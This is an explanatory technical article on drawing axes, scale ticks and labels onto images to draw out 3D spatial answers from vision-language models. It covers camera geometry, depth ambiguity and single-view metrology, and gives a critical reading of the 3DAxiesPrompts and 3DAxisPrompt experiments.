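# Drawing Axes, Scales and Labels on Images to Elicit 3D Spatial Answers from Vision-Language Models

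## What an overlay is and what it means to elicit a capability

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An overlay is anything a person or program draws on the image before the model receives it, such as axes, a grid, dots, numbers, or a circle around one object. Many papers call it a visual prompt. Researchers draw overlays on pictures of three-dimensional scenes because the marks often change a model's answers, sometimes greatly, even though the scene and the question stay the same.

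A photograph of a chair shows its height in pixels but may contain nothing that converts pixels into centimetres, so a model asked how tall the chair is has to estimate from the usual size of chairs. If someone draws three axes on the photograph, starting from one corner of the chair, with evenly spaced, numbered ticks, the model can follow the vertical axis to the level of the chair's top and report the number there. *3DAxiesPrompts* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) did this with an upside-down chair and GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of that year. It placed the origin at the back corner and ran one axis along the chair leg, and it reports that GPT-4V could then give the chair's height and leg length accurately. When GPT-4V was given a different, unmarked scene, its reply was a request for axes and a scale.

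Whoever draws the axes has to know which way they run and how long one unit is, and the overlay adds that knowledge to the picture. A better answer may therefore come from an ability that the plain question failed to bring out, from the facts that the overlay supplied, or from a lucky choice of marks.

### How a drawn mark reaches the model

Language models work on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, each represented by a long list of numbers. To convert an image into the same form, an encoder cuts it into small square patches, turns the colour values of each patch into a list of numbers, and runs the lists through layers that update each patch's list using information from the others. Usually, a small connecting network then converts the results into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image and question tokens as one sequence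 and produces its answer one token at a time. One common encoder takes images 336 pixels wide and high and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all.

Each image token also carries a code for its position in the picture. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *S-Mind* that in the open Qwen models this code records a token's place in time and in the image plane, but not its distance from the camera. The models have to infer depth from the content of the patches, using cues such as shading, overlap, perspective and familiar sizes.

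An overlay has no channel of its own. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, wrote this down as a formula for their numbered labels, and it holds for any drawn mark. An ordinary query is

answer = F(image, question)

where F is the model. With an overlay it becomes

answer = F(overlay(image), question)

F and the question are the same in both lines. Only some pixel values differ, and therefore some tokens.

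This simple arrangement has drawbacks. A mark hides whatever lies beneath it. A numeral a few pixels high may blur into its patch, so the model can't get a unit of length from it. The input doesn't label a red line as an annotation rather than a cable in the room, so the model has to infer this from similar pictures in its training data. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey of the field, *Visual Prompting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, that models sometimes neglect or misinterpret marks, which they attribute to a lack of varied marked images in training. Some systems avoid the problem by taking a point or a box as a separate input and encoding it directly, but this requires a model built for the purpose.

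### Four kinds of spatial question

"Spatial" covers tasks that have rather little in common, and an overlay that helps with one may do nothing for another.

Relative depth questions are about order, such as whether the lamp is nearer than the sofa, so answering them requires no unit or origin. The 2D image also gives strong hints. When objects stand on the same floor and are seen from above, the one lower in the frame is usually nearer. Dan (2026) found that this rule was correct for all 480 statements about which object is closer in *CueClash*, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes. A model could therefore score perfectly on those statements without understanding the layout.

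A question about a point's x, y and z coordinates has no answer until someone fixes an origin, the directions of the axes and a unit. On a photograph with no overlay, the question is therefore incomplete as well as hard. Liu and colleagues used a version of this question in which the user gives the coordinates of one marked point and the model works out those of the others.

Metric size, such as the chair's height in centimetres, needs a unit but no origin. Comparing two sizes needs no unit, but it does need a correction for distance, which models can get wrong. In one of Dan's scenes, a cube 1.12 units wide would fit through a 1.85-unit gap between two other objects. But the cube is nearer the camera, so it spans 132 pixels in the picture and the gap spans only 60. Given this picture, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit. All three answered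 correctly when Dan replaced the picture with an overhead map drawn to scale.

Matching across views means finding the point in a second photograph that shows the same physical point as one in the first. This requires no axes or units, but the model has to relate the two camera positions, and it may fail at that even when it handles each picture well on its own. Fu and colleagues trained a small decoder to recover the 3D position of each image token from the internal states of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The decoder recovered about 61% of the points in the first image and 11% of those in the other images, which it had to place in the first image's coordinate frame.

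### Elicitation and the lower bound

Elicitation means changing the prompt, the tools or the training so that a test shows more of what a model can do. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the aim as unlocking or enhancing abilities that are latent in a model after training. Its list of techniques includes prompts that break a task into steps, access to a Python interpreter, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. Drawing on the image would fit on that list, since it also changes the prompt.

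Elicitation matters because correct answers are better evidence that a model has an ability than wrong answers are that it lacks one. If a model answers many varied questions correctly, and guessing and leaked answers do not explain its score, then it can answer such questions. A model that answers them wrongly may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the question or stopped too early. If s(p) is a model's true success rate with setup p, which includes the wording, the tools and anything drawn on the image, then the best the model can do is the maximum of s(p) over all setups. No single setup can exceed that maximum, so evaluators usually read a test score as a lower bound on ability, with some allowance for chance in the particular items.

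A typical test can fall far below the maximum. The AI Security Institute cites research in which the gains from elicitation were comparable to those from multiplying training compute by five to twenty. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) kept the models and questions fixed and varied the scaffold, the program around a model that organises its planning and tool use. On the harder of two levels of general-assistant tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points across three scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the difference to 14 points, which is still large enough to change how models rank.

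Low scores also call for caution because, as *The Elicitation Game* notes, people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models long after their release. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its results as a conservative lower bound because its protocol was deliberately simple and more elaborate methods might produce higher scores.

What the inequality shows depends on which setups are permitted, though. Dan also gave the three models the ground coordinates of every object and a definition of each relation, and they answered 99 to 100% of the items correctly. That score is a lower bound on what they can compute from coordinates, but it isn't a valid measure of what they can recover from a photograph. Drawing a numbered axis on the image falls somewhere between clarifying the question and supplying a table of coordinates, and disputes over what a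 prompted score proves are mostly about where between the two it falls.

### From coloured regions to drawn axes

The first overlays in this line of work only pointed at things. One early method, Colorful Prompt Tuning, tinted each candidate region a different colour and had a captioning model predict the colour of the object that a phrase described. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023) drew red circles on images, as a person might with a marker pen. CLIP takes an image and a sentence and returns a score for how well they match, rather than a text answer. To find a dog's right ear, the researchers made many copies of the photograph, each with a thin red circle at a different spot, and scored every copy against "an image of the right ear of a dog". The circle in the highest-scoring copy marked the predicted location.

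The standard alternative to drawing circles is to crop the image around each spot. In a task that matched the names of bird parts to places in the photograph, circles got 46.5% right, crops 15.8% and random guessing 8.2%. Circles also beat crops on all six animal classes of a second dataset. Circles probably do better because they keep the rest of the bird in view, which a crop removes.

The look of the mark had a surprisingly large effect on the score. Averaged over colours and sizes, circles scored 33.5%, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. The best circle scored 13 points higher than the average circle, although both marked the same thing. Red was the best colour, averaging 36.4% against 32.4% for yellow, but scores for a single colour varied by four or five points with the size of the circle, so the evidence for red in particular is weak.

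Shtedritski and colleagues suspected that CLIP responds to red circles because its training data included them. They trained a classifier to search six million images from a public portion of that data, checked the 10,000 likeliest by hand, and found 70 with marks drawn on them, roughly 0.001%. The classifier can miss images, so the real share is probably higher, but the marks are clearly rare. The largest CLIP model scored 58.2% on the bird task with an improved matching step and the smallest 19.1%, which fits the researchers' view that only large models learn something so uncommon.

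Drawing a circle also raised the share of 1,000 synthetic faces that the largest model put in a criminal category, from 63.9% to 80.9%. The researchers guess that police footage and missing-person reports in the training data are responsible. Whatever the cause, a mark meant as a neutral pointer can change an answer for reasons unrelated to location.

Another limitation of a circle is that it gives the text no name for what it encloses. In October 2023 Yang and colleagues put numbers on image regions, so that a question or an answer could refer to "region 7". Two months later Liu and colleagues drew their axes, using the overlay to measure objects rather than identify them. *3DAxisPrompt* (2025) applied the idea to GPT-4o and combined axes and markers with outlines around regions.

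### What the models of late 2026 can do

GPT-4V and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, so their failures on unmarked pictures are a poor guide to current systems. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models in September 2026, each at its strongest suitable reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed best on all the spatial tasks below.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Next-best general model | Reference |
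|---|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial reasoning (%) | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 (human) |
| 3D and multi-view reasoning (%) | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 (human) |
| Finding a described object in 3D (%) | 73.8 | 63.1 | 95.0 (human) |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.44 (specialist model) |
| 3D reconstruction error (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.72 | 0.61 (specialist model) |

The best model therefore performs close to human level on questions that require reasoning about a scene. It still trails specialized software when the output must be metrically exact, and its reconstruction error is about 2.3 times that of the specialized software.

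Scores also vary a good deal between kinds of question, which an average doesn't show. Fu and colleagues reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.5% and 98.0% on a set of questions about a scene photographed by a turning camera. The same models scored 57.0% and 56.0% on a benchmark that asks where things lie from the viewpoint of the camera or of a person in the scene.

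At low reasoning effort, Dan's three models judged 76 to 86% of statements correctly from the picture alone, but they did much better when the flat picture happened to suggest the right answer. On the medium tier, GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of those items and 61% of the items where the picture misled. Some of that gap reflects harder items, since the misleading cases for two of the five relations also involved hidden contacts or borderline alignments. Leaving out those two relations shrinks the models' gaps from between 18 and 37 points to between 7 and 29. When asked to draw the scene from above, the models mostly kept objects in the right depth order but compressed the distances. Dan scored these maps from 0, for a copy of the picture, to 1, for the true layout. GPT-5.5 scored about 0 on the medium tier and 0.12 on the hard one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.60 and 0.63, near what researchers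 have reported for human observers, who also compress depth.

How well a model estimates absolute distance seems to depend heavily on the information it receives with the image. *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (2026) gave models a single colour photograph and asked for the objects, their bounding boxes and their distances from the camera. GPT-5.4 found 95.9% of the objects and located them well in two dimensions, but its depth estimates were too inaccurate for typical robot manipulation. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received the images together with camera parameters, the numbers that describe a camera's lens and position. In the examples reported, its depth estimates for object centres were off by a few centimetres on average. Because the two experiments used different models and scenes, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from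 the newer model and how much from the camera parameters. These parameters provide in text some of the geometry that an axis overlay provides in the image.

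## What axes and a scale add to a flat picture

A camera records the direction of each visible point but not its distance. Two short formulas describe the camera's geometry, which determines how much of the missing distance information a drawn axis can restore.

### From a point in the room to a pixel

The standard model treats the camera as a pinhole, so that light travels from each point in a straight line through one tiny opening. Take positions relative to the opening, with X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres forward. The point then lands in pixel column u and row v, where

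u = c_x + f · X / Z

v = c_y + f · Y / Z

Here (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels, which sets how large things appear. *Camera Modeling and Calibration*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computer vision, gives a simple way to measure f. A chessboard 20 cm wide, photographed with a phone from 31 cm away, spans 2,002 pixels, so f = 31 × 2,002 / 20, or about 3,103. The phone's published lens and sensor sizes give 3,024.

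Both formulas divide by Z. If X, Y and Z all double, u and v stay the same.

### Two cups on one pixel

Suppose a level camera stands 1.5 m above the floor, with a focal length of 1000 pixels and its image centre at (960, 540). A cup stands on a table 0.75 m high, 3 m away and 0.6 m to the right. Its base is 0.75 m below the camera, so

u = 960 + 1000 × 0.6 / 3 = 1160

v = 540 + 1000 × 0.75 / 3 = 790

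Now put a cup on the floor instead, 6 m away and 1.2 m to the right. Its base is 1.5 m below the camera, so

u = 960 + 1000 × 1.2 / 6 = 1160

v = 540 + 1000 × 1.5 / 6 = 790

The two cups appear at the same pixel. So would a cup on a stool half a metre high, 4 m away and 0.8 m to the right. This is called depth ambiguity, because one pixel could show any of many 3D points along the same line of sight. In this room the line of sight hits the floor at 6 m, so the pixel alone gives only a maximum distance.

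The cup's size in the image doesn't determine its distance by geometry alone either, because a 10 cm cup at 3 m and a 20 cm cup at 6 m are both 33 pixels tall. Someone who knows how big cups usually are would guess that it is on the table. *Single-view Geometry*, a chapter used in university teaching, gives a more extreme example, a photograph of a man in a field that could equally show floating objects or a painting lying on the ground. Infinitely many scenes could produce any given picture, though very few of them are plausible.

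Suppose someone draws an axis along the floor, starting under the camera and running straight ahead, with a numbered tick at every metre. The 6 m tick falls on row 790, level with the base of the cup. A model that takes the distance from the tick level with the cup's base will answer 6 m, which is right for the cup on the floor but double the true distance for the cup on the table. The axis looks the same in both pictures, so it doesn't show whether the cup is on the floor or the table.

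Knowing which surface the cup stands on is enough to locate it. If the cup is on the floor, then Y = 1.5, so the second formula gives Z = 1000 × 1.5 / (790 − 540) = 6 m and the first gives X = (1160 − 960) × 6 / 1000 = 1.2 m. If the cup is on the table, the same steps with Y = 0.75 give 3 m and 0.6 m. In a real photograph, the tabletop, the table legs and the cup's shadow usually show which surface it is on, but the model has to infer this from the scene because the axis doesn't mark it. An overlay could mark the surface with a vertical line from the cup down to the floor, but whoever draws the line must already know where the cup is. For the cup on the table, the line would end on row 1040, level with the 3 m tick.

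### Ticks crowd together with distance

For points on the floor of this room, the second formula becomes v = 540 + 1500 / Z, which gives these positions for the ticks:

| Distance | Pixel row | Gap from the previous tick | Cost of a 10-pixel misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1040 | – | 6 cm |
| 4 m | 915 | 125 pixels | 11 cm |
| 5 m | 840 | 75 pixels | 17 cm |
| 6 m | 790 | 50 pixels | 24 cm |

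Each pixel of error changes the distance estimate by Z² divided by the product of focal length and camera height, so the effect grows with the square of the distance. At 12 m, a 10-pixel error shifts the estimate by almost a metre. The encoder can make this worse. If a model shrinks this 1920-pixel-wide picture to fit the 336-pixel encoder described earlier, each patch covers 80 pixels of the original, and the stretch from 5 m to 6 m can fit inside one patch. Models that accept larger images lose less detail.

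Reading between ticks adds another error. If the axis has ticks only at 3 m and 6 m, the row halfway between them is row 915, where the floor is 4 m away. A model that divides the gap evenly will answer 4.5 m, half a metre too far, even if it located the object perfectly.

The person drawing the axis can make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues describe marking their scale lines at equal spacing from the origin, which is correct if the spacing is equal in the room. If it were equal on the picture instead, and the 3 m and 6 m ticks were in the right place, the ticks labelled 4 m and 5 m would lie at 3.6 m and 4.5 m.

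Reading a chair's height off a vertical axis is easier than reading how far away the chair is. When the camera is level, every point on a vertical pole has the same depth, Z, so equal steps along the pole are equal steps in the picture. When the camera tilts, the steps in the picture become unequal. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota include a photograph with a height ruler drawn in, marked from 20 to 200 cm, and a warning that the "spacing is not regular".

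### What one picture and one known length determine

*Single View Metrology* (1999), by Criminisi, Reid and Zisserman, is the standard treatment of how to measure a scene from a single photograph. Their method uses the horizon of the floor, which is the line on which parallel floor lines appear to meet, and the point where vertical lines appear to meet. In one example, paving stones and the edges of a phone box were enough to find both. From these they compute ratios, such as how tall one upright object is compared with another, without knowing the focal length or where the camera stood. To convert the height ratios into centimetres, they need one known height in the scene.

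For a level camera, *Single-view Geometry* reduces the calculation to one line:

object height / camera height = (base row − top row) / (base row − horizon row)

In the room with the cups, the horizon is at row 540. A table leg 3 m away runs from row 1040 up to row 790, so the table is 250/500, or half, as high as the camera. If the table measures 0.75 m, the camera is 1.5 m above the floor. If a person elsewhere in the room has their feet at row 840 and the top of their head at row 500, their height is 340/300 of the camera's, or 1.7 m. The table's height is therefore enough to calculate the height of a person at a different distance, without using the focal length.

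This can be quite accurate. In an image from a cheap security camera, Criminisi and colleagues measured a 190 cm tall man at 190.6 cm. With one reference height, the uncertainty at three standard deviations was ±4.1 cm. It fell to ±2.9 cm when they added the heights of a filing cabinet and a table. An overlay with several correct scale markers should help in the same way, if the model combines them.

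The method still requires someone to specify where each object meets the floor. To measure a file on a table, the researchers first had to relate the plane of the tabletop to the plane of the floor, the same problem as with the two cups. Measuring distances across the floor also requires more than a reference height. For a complete 3D model of one scene, they used four floor points with known coordinates and two reference lengths. Their reconstruction of Piero della Francesca's painting *Flagellation* recovered the layout only up to an overall scale, and the people came out as flat silhouettes because one image doesn't show their volume.

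A full set of metric axes provides much more information than a single length. *Camera Modeling and Calibration* shows that six points with known 3D coordinates are enough, under certain conditions, to recover the camera's position, direction and internal parameters. Its test with 12 measured points in an office gave a camera height of 171.8 cm for a phone held at about 170 cm. Three drawn axes with an origin and two numbered ticks each provide seven such points. In principle, a correct axis overlay therefore contains the whole camera geometry, but a vision-language model may extract none of it and just read the nearest tick.

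### Getting the unit without a drawn scale

Without a drawn scale, a model can get the unit from what it knows about the world. *Single View Metrology in the Wild* (2020) used a trained network to find the absolute size of a scene from the typical heights of people and cars.

Familiar sizes help less if the focal length is unknown. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula h = fH / Z, where h is an object's height in pixels, f the focal length, H the object's real height and Z its distance. Knowing that chairs are about 90 cm tall gives H. But doubling both f and Z leaves h unchanged, so a zoomed-in picture of a distant chair can match an ordinary picture of a near one. A model that assumes the focal length of its training images should therefore misjudge distance when the real focal length is different. Shrinking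 an image to 80% of its size lowers f to 80% too, so such a model should place everything 25% too far away.

To test this, they trained two small vision-language models to locate objects in 3D using images from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, and then resized the test images. The first model's detection score, out of a perfect 100, fell from 45.7 to 24.3 on images at 80% size and to 31.6 on images at 120%. The second model's score fell from 46.5 to 25.8 at 80% and to 33.2 at 120%. The predicted positions also shifted systematically, as the formula implies. Both models were trained on images from a narrow range of cameras, so resizing may affect models with more varied training less.

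The researchers call the ambiguity irresolvable without camera parameters, which is true if all you have is one object's height in pixels, but a whole photograph can contain more information. *Single-view Geometry* explains that if a building's lines show vanishing points for three perpendicular directions, those points usually determine the focal length. But even specialized depth software doesn't reliably recover it. Cropping a picture and enlarging the crop leaves every real distance unchanged, yet *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) found that metric depth models respond as if the camera had moved closer. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) found that these models still fail in everyday scenes, mostly by getting the scale wrong. In one class of these models, a focal length that is wrong by some factor makes every depth wrong by the same factor.

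Vision-language models can estimate depth well once they have the focal length. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) rescaled every image to a common focal length and trained a model that can outperform specialist depth software. This suggests that the failures above come more from missing information than from an inability to learn depth.

Vision-language models can also estimate the sizes of familiar objects. In *UniMetric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the plausible height ranges of such objects and used the answers to work out how many meters one unit represents in 3D reconstructions of unknown scale. If a car is 0.5 units tall in the reconstruction and the model estimates that cars are 1.4 to 1.6 m tall, one unit is 2.8 to 3.2 m. A door that is 0.7 units tall, with an estimated height of 2.0 to 2.1 m, narrows that range to about 2.86 to 3.0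 m. In a controlled test with exact relative heights, the average scale error was 4.5 to 7.2% with one object measurement, depending on the dataset, and 1.1 to 2.2% with up to 50.

So for scenes full of cars, doors and people, a drawn scale may supply a unit that the model could have estimated fairly well, though it probably couldn't have done so for a boulder or an abstract sculpture. *UniMetric* also used other software for the geometry, so its results are weak evidence of whether a vision-language model can apply its knowledge of sizes to a picture unaided.

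There is evidence that models often can't use a known length when they are given one. In *Metric-Bench*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a photograph of a room and the real sizes or positions of several objects in it, then asked for a measurement of another object. Each score is the share of answers within the allowed error, averaged over ten tolerances from 50% down to 5%. People scored 76.8, GPT-5-mini 37.8 and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, 39.2. On questions about distances between objects, GPT-5-mini scored only 22.7. All the models tested were small or older, so the best current models may do much better.

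Training raised the score of a smaller Qwen model from 37.0 to 48.6. Some of that gain may come from better use of the reference lengths. But the training and test rooms came from the same collection of scans, so the model could also have learned the collection's usual furniture sizes or typical camera focal length.

### Emphasis, convention and supplied information

An overlay can help a model answer a 3D question by emphasising or naming something already visible, by fixing a convention the question assumes, or by supplying facts about the scene. A higher score means something different in each case. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine two different scenes that produce the same photograph. If a correct overlay would have to differ between them, it supplies information that the pixels alone don't determine.

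A label with the number 7 on the cup identifies it but adds nothing about its distance, because the label would be the same whether the cup stood on the table or the floor. A printed note saying "3 m" next to the cup supplies its depth, because the note would be correct in only one of these cases. Metric floor ticks are identical for the two cups, as shown above, so they don't supply the cup's position along its line of sight. They do supply the real size of the scene. A half-size replica of the room, photographed from half the height, would give the same picture, but the tick labelled 3 m would have to read 1.5 m.

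Conventions are choices about how to describe the room, not facts about it. With the origin on the floor under the camera, x to the right, y up and z forward, the cup on the table is at (0.6, 0.75, 3) in metres. Moving the origin to a corner of the table changes all three numbers, even though the cup hasn't moved. Keeping the original origin but pointing z backwards changes the 3 to −3 and turns the left-handed system into a right-handed one. Liu and colleagues used both kinds of system, depending on the scene and task. A model that gives −3 without being told the direction of z hasn't made a spatial error.

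A sentence in the prompt can state a convention just as well as a drawing can, but drawn axes usually also show how the camera is tilted, because a floor axis has to run towards the right point on the horizon. Similarly, "answer in metres" only sets a convention, while a mark showing how far one metre reaches in the picture gives a fact about the scene. A mark that defines the table's edge as one unit sets a convention and leaves the real size open.

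| Overlay | Emphasis or name | Convention | Supplied information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel grid | Names places in the picture | 2D coordinates only | None about the scene |
| Numbered label | Names an object | None | Little, unless the choice of objects gives something away |
| Axes with an arbitrary unit | Little | Origin, directions, unit | How the axes run in the picture |
| Metric axes from a 3D scan | Little | Origin, directions, unit | Real size and camera geometry |

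A program can draw a pixel grid without any information about the room. Scaffold prompting, one published version, covers the image with dots labeled with their coordinates. Both cups would have the same coordinates, (1160, 790). The grid can still help indirectly, because a model that has the camera's height and focal length needs an accurate row number to calculate that a cup on the floor is 6 m away.

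Numbered labels can give the model slightly more information than a name for each object. If segmentation software places the labels, it has already separated each object from its background, so the model doesn't have to. If only the two relevant objects have labels, the model also doesn't need to find them among the others.

Metric axes from a 3D scan add the most. *3DAxisPrompt* inserted axes into a point cloud, a scan made up of measured 3D points, before rendering the picture, so the ticks match the scan's measurements. It put the origin at a corner of the box enclosing the scan so that every coordinate was positive. With the axes alone, GPT-4o's position estimates were still inaccurate, especially in depth. Crowded ticks and depth ambiguity would produce that pattern, but so could poor depth perception in GPT-4o. When such axes raise a score, all three contributions may be responsible,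 and separating them requires comparison images, such as the same axes without numbers.

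## Experiments that draw axes and scale markers

Two studies with Dingning Liu as first author introduced drawn axes as a prompt. The first, in 2023, tested GPT-4V on pictures of single pieces of furniture and compared axes with and without numbers. The second, *3DAxisPrompt* (2025), tested GPT-4o and three other models on scans of whole rooms. Both report large gains, but some of the gain may come from making the question answerable, or from coordinates that the models received as text.

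### Axes along the edges of furniture

The 2023 researchers picked chairs, tables, sofas and cabinets because these have straight vertical lines and flat faces for the axes to follow. They chose an origin to suit each object and drew the axes and ticks by hand on several views.

In the main test, GPT-4V received a picture and the object's height, width and length in words, and had to give the coordinates of marked points. It did the test once with the original pictures and once with the overlay.

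| | Chair | Table | Sofa | Cabinet | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| With axes and ticks | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The score roughly tripled for every kind of furniture. The 0.85 is hard to interpret, though, because the paper reports neither the number of objects and questions nor the scoring rule, which might have required exact coordinates or accepted anything within a fifth of the object's height. The paper also doesn't say whether GPT-4V got more than one attempt at a question. In one example, a sofa seen from above with the height axis pointing towards the camera, GPT-4V misread the height and changed its analysis only after a person corrected it.

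A further experiment removed the scale but kept the axes. GPT-4V scored 0.64 without the scale and 0.83 with it. The full overlay scored 0.85 in the earlier experiment, and the scores for tables and cabinets also differ by a point or two between the experiments. If the second set of scores came from a repeat run, chance variation between runs is small compared with the gain.

About two thirds of the improvement, from 0.29 to 0.64, came before the picture had any scale, perhaps because the prompt already gave the object's dimensions. If a cabinet is 40 units wide, 80 high and 30 deep, and the axes start at a bottom corner, the opposite top corner is at (40, 80, 30). A model can get this right by recognising the corner, seeing which way each axis runs and copying three numbers from the prompt, without estimating any depth. If many of the marked points were corners, unnumbered axes would help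 mostly by showing the origin and the axis directions.

The remaining gain, from 0.64 to 0.83, may not come from the ticks alone. According to Liu and colleagues, the prompts for the unnumbered axes gave the object's height and width, while those for the full overlay also gave accurate point coordinates. If the scored test used these prompts, the added coordinates in the text could also have raised the score.

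The researchers tried two other tasks, but the only evidence for them is example conversations. In one task, GPT-4V had to match a point in a picture with axes to the same point in another picture. It succeeded in three of four examples in the appendix, and in the fourth its output was a request for more annotation, such as axes, on the second picture.

The other task was to locate objects in a room. The prompt described a table 100 units long and 40 wide, with a computer at (40, 20, 0). When the user asked for the position of a flower pot in the picture without the overlay, GPT-4V replied that it couldn't physically measure distances in an image. For the picture with the overlay, the user asked about some cups instead. GPT-4V answered (50, 20, 0), then agreed when the user gave the correct position as (80, 20, 0). The paper counts this as an accurate analysis with some deviation, but the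 answer was off by nearly a third of the table's length, and GPT-4V's agreement with the correction isn't evidence that it could find the cups.

The researchers describe these as tasks that their experiments had shown the method could complete stably, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it would work on a new task.

### Axes inside a scanned room

*3DAxisPrompt* automates most of the drawing. The program places the origin at a corner of the scan and aligns the room with the axes using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread. In a long rectangular room, the first direction usually follows the longer walls, so the x and y axes are parallel to the walls. In a square room, the points spread about equally in every direction along the floor, so the axes may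 be at an angle to the walls.

The program then renders the scan and its axes from several viewpoints. A person clicks on each object of interest, and the segmentation model Segment Anything finds its boundary. The tool draws a coloured contour 4 pixels outside the boundary and adds a letter rather than a number, which could be confused with the values on the axes.

The researchers used GPT-4o without training it for the task. They sent the pictures through the ChatGPT interface and started a new chat for each scene so that information from one couldn't carry over to the next. Their quota limited them to 20 randomly selected scenes from each dataset.

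They measured errors with this formula:

error = average over scenes of [average over objects of D(predicted position, true position) / max(x)]

D is either the distance to the object's centre or the shortest distance to a box around the object. The paper calls the result a normalized root mean squared error, but the formula averages the distances without squaring them. The denominator max(x) is presumably the largest coordinate in the scene. If that is 6 m, an error of 0.391 means the answers are on average 2.3 m from the object's centre.

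These are the main results for ScanNet, the collection of indoor scans mentioned earlier. Lower is better.

| Model and overlay | Error to centre | Error to box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, marks but no axes | none given | none given |
| GPT-4o, axes only | 0.391 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o, axes and 3D marks | 0.333 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o, axes and contours | 0.320 | 0.175 |
| GPT-4o, axes, letters and contours | 0.262 | 0.133 |
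| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same overlay | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| Grok-3, same overlay | 0.319 | 0.195 |
| DeepSeek-R1, same overlay | 0.304 | 0.173 |

A simple baseline for these numbers is a model that reads the room's size off the axes and always answers with the middle of the room. If objects are spread evenly over a square floor, its average error, measured as distance from the true position, is 0.38 times the length of a side. If the room is 70% as wide as it is long, the average error is 0.33 times the length. Real furniture often stands along the walls, which would make the error somewhat larger.

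GPT-4o's error with axes alone is 0.391, about what this guess would produce. Grok-3's error with the full overlay is 0.319, only slightly better. GPT-4o outperforms the guess when given letters and contours, and Claude outperforms it by a wide margin.

Several percentages in the paper's text don't match its table. The text gives a 44.0% reduction in the error to the box for letters and contours compared with axes alone, but in the table this error falls from 0.296 to 0.133, which is 55%. The 44% figure matches the fall in the error to the centre from 0.391 to 0.219, but the 0.219 comes from a run with a changed prompt. The text also gives a 7% reduction in the error to the centre for outlining objects with boxes in different colours instead of red, but that error fell from 0.376 to 0.311, which is 17%.

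The 55% comes from comparing two overlays that both include axes, so it measures the benefit of letters and contours. The table has no number for what the axes add to an unmarked picture.

The changed prompt asked GPT-4o to think step by step and also gave it the coordinates of a nearby object. The error to the centre fell from 0.262 to 0.219, a 16% reduction, though the paper's text reports 19.2%. Some or all of that gain could come from the extra coordinates. If a chair stands next to a bed and the prompt gives the bed's position, repeating that position is a fairly good answer. Claude's errors were the same to three decimal places with and without these additions, which would be surprising if the researchers ran it with both prompts.

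The researchers think that marks work better when they are eye-catching and follow an object's boundary closely. The contours fit this explanation better than the boxes do, since adding red boxes to the marks raised the error to the centre from 0.333 to 0.376. But with 20 scenes and no error ranges, many of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the best overlay using the same scenes on which they reported its score, so that score may be somewhat too high.

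On ScanNet, GPT-4o couldn't give positions when the axes had no ticks, and removing the axis labels raised the error to the box by 37%. The error fell as the number of views grew, with eight views giving a 41% improvement over one.

The failure without ticks contrasts with the 2023 study, in which GPT-4V still scored 0.64 without a scale, probably because the prompts gave the furniture's dimensions in words and so provided another source for the unit.

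Parts of the 2025 paper also use "success" in a weak sense. Its appendix contains six conversations about the same flower-patterned chair, each with different marks on the picture. GPT-4o gave the chair's y coordinate as about 0.9 in one, 1.5 in another and 2.0 in a third. The researchers concluded that all the mark formats successfully elicited spatial positions. That is true if it means GPT-4o replied with coordinates, but most of these positions must have been wrong.

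### A baseline with no frame of reference

The first row of the table has no scores, which *3DAxisPrompt* interprets as a failure of 3D localization without the axes. But the requested coordinates were in a frame that only the axes showed.

In a room that measures 5 m from left to right and 4 m from back to front, a chair might stand 1 m from the left wall and 1.5 m from the back wall. Its coordinates are (1, 1.5) measured from the back left corner and (4, 2.5) measured from the front right corner. The origin could be at any of the four corners and the x-axis could run along either wall, so eight different coordinate pairs are correct. A model that knew the room's exact layout but had to guess the origin and axes would give the researchers' pair one time in eight.

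Any model would fail this baseline, as would a person who could measure the scene directly. The missing scores therefore don't show that the axes bring out an ability GPT-4o lacks without them. The comparison does show that axes can make a question answerable, which is useful in practice.

A fair baseline would use the unmarked picture and describe the frame in words, for example "the origin is the floor corner beside the door, x runs along the window wall, and all lengths are in metres". The researchers could also have asked for a quantity that doesn't depend on a frame, such as the distance from the chair to the bed. Or they could have let the model choose its own frame, then rotated and shifted its answers to best fit the true positions before scoring them.

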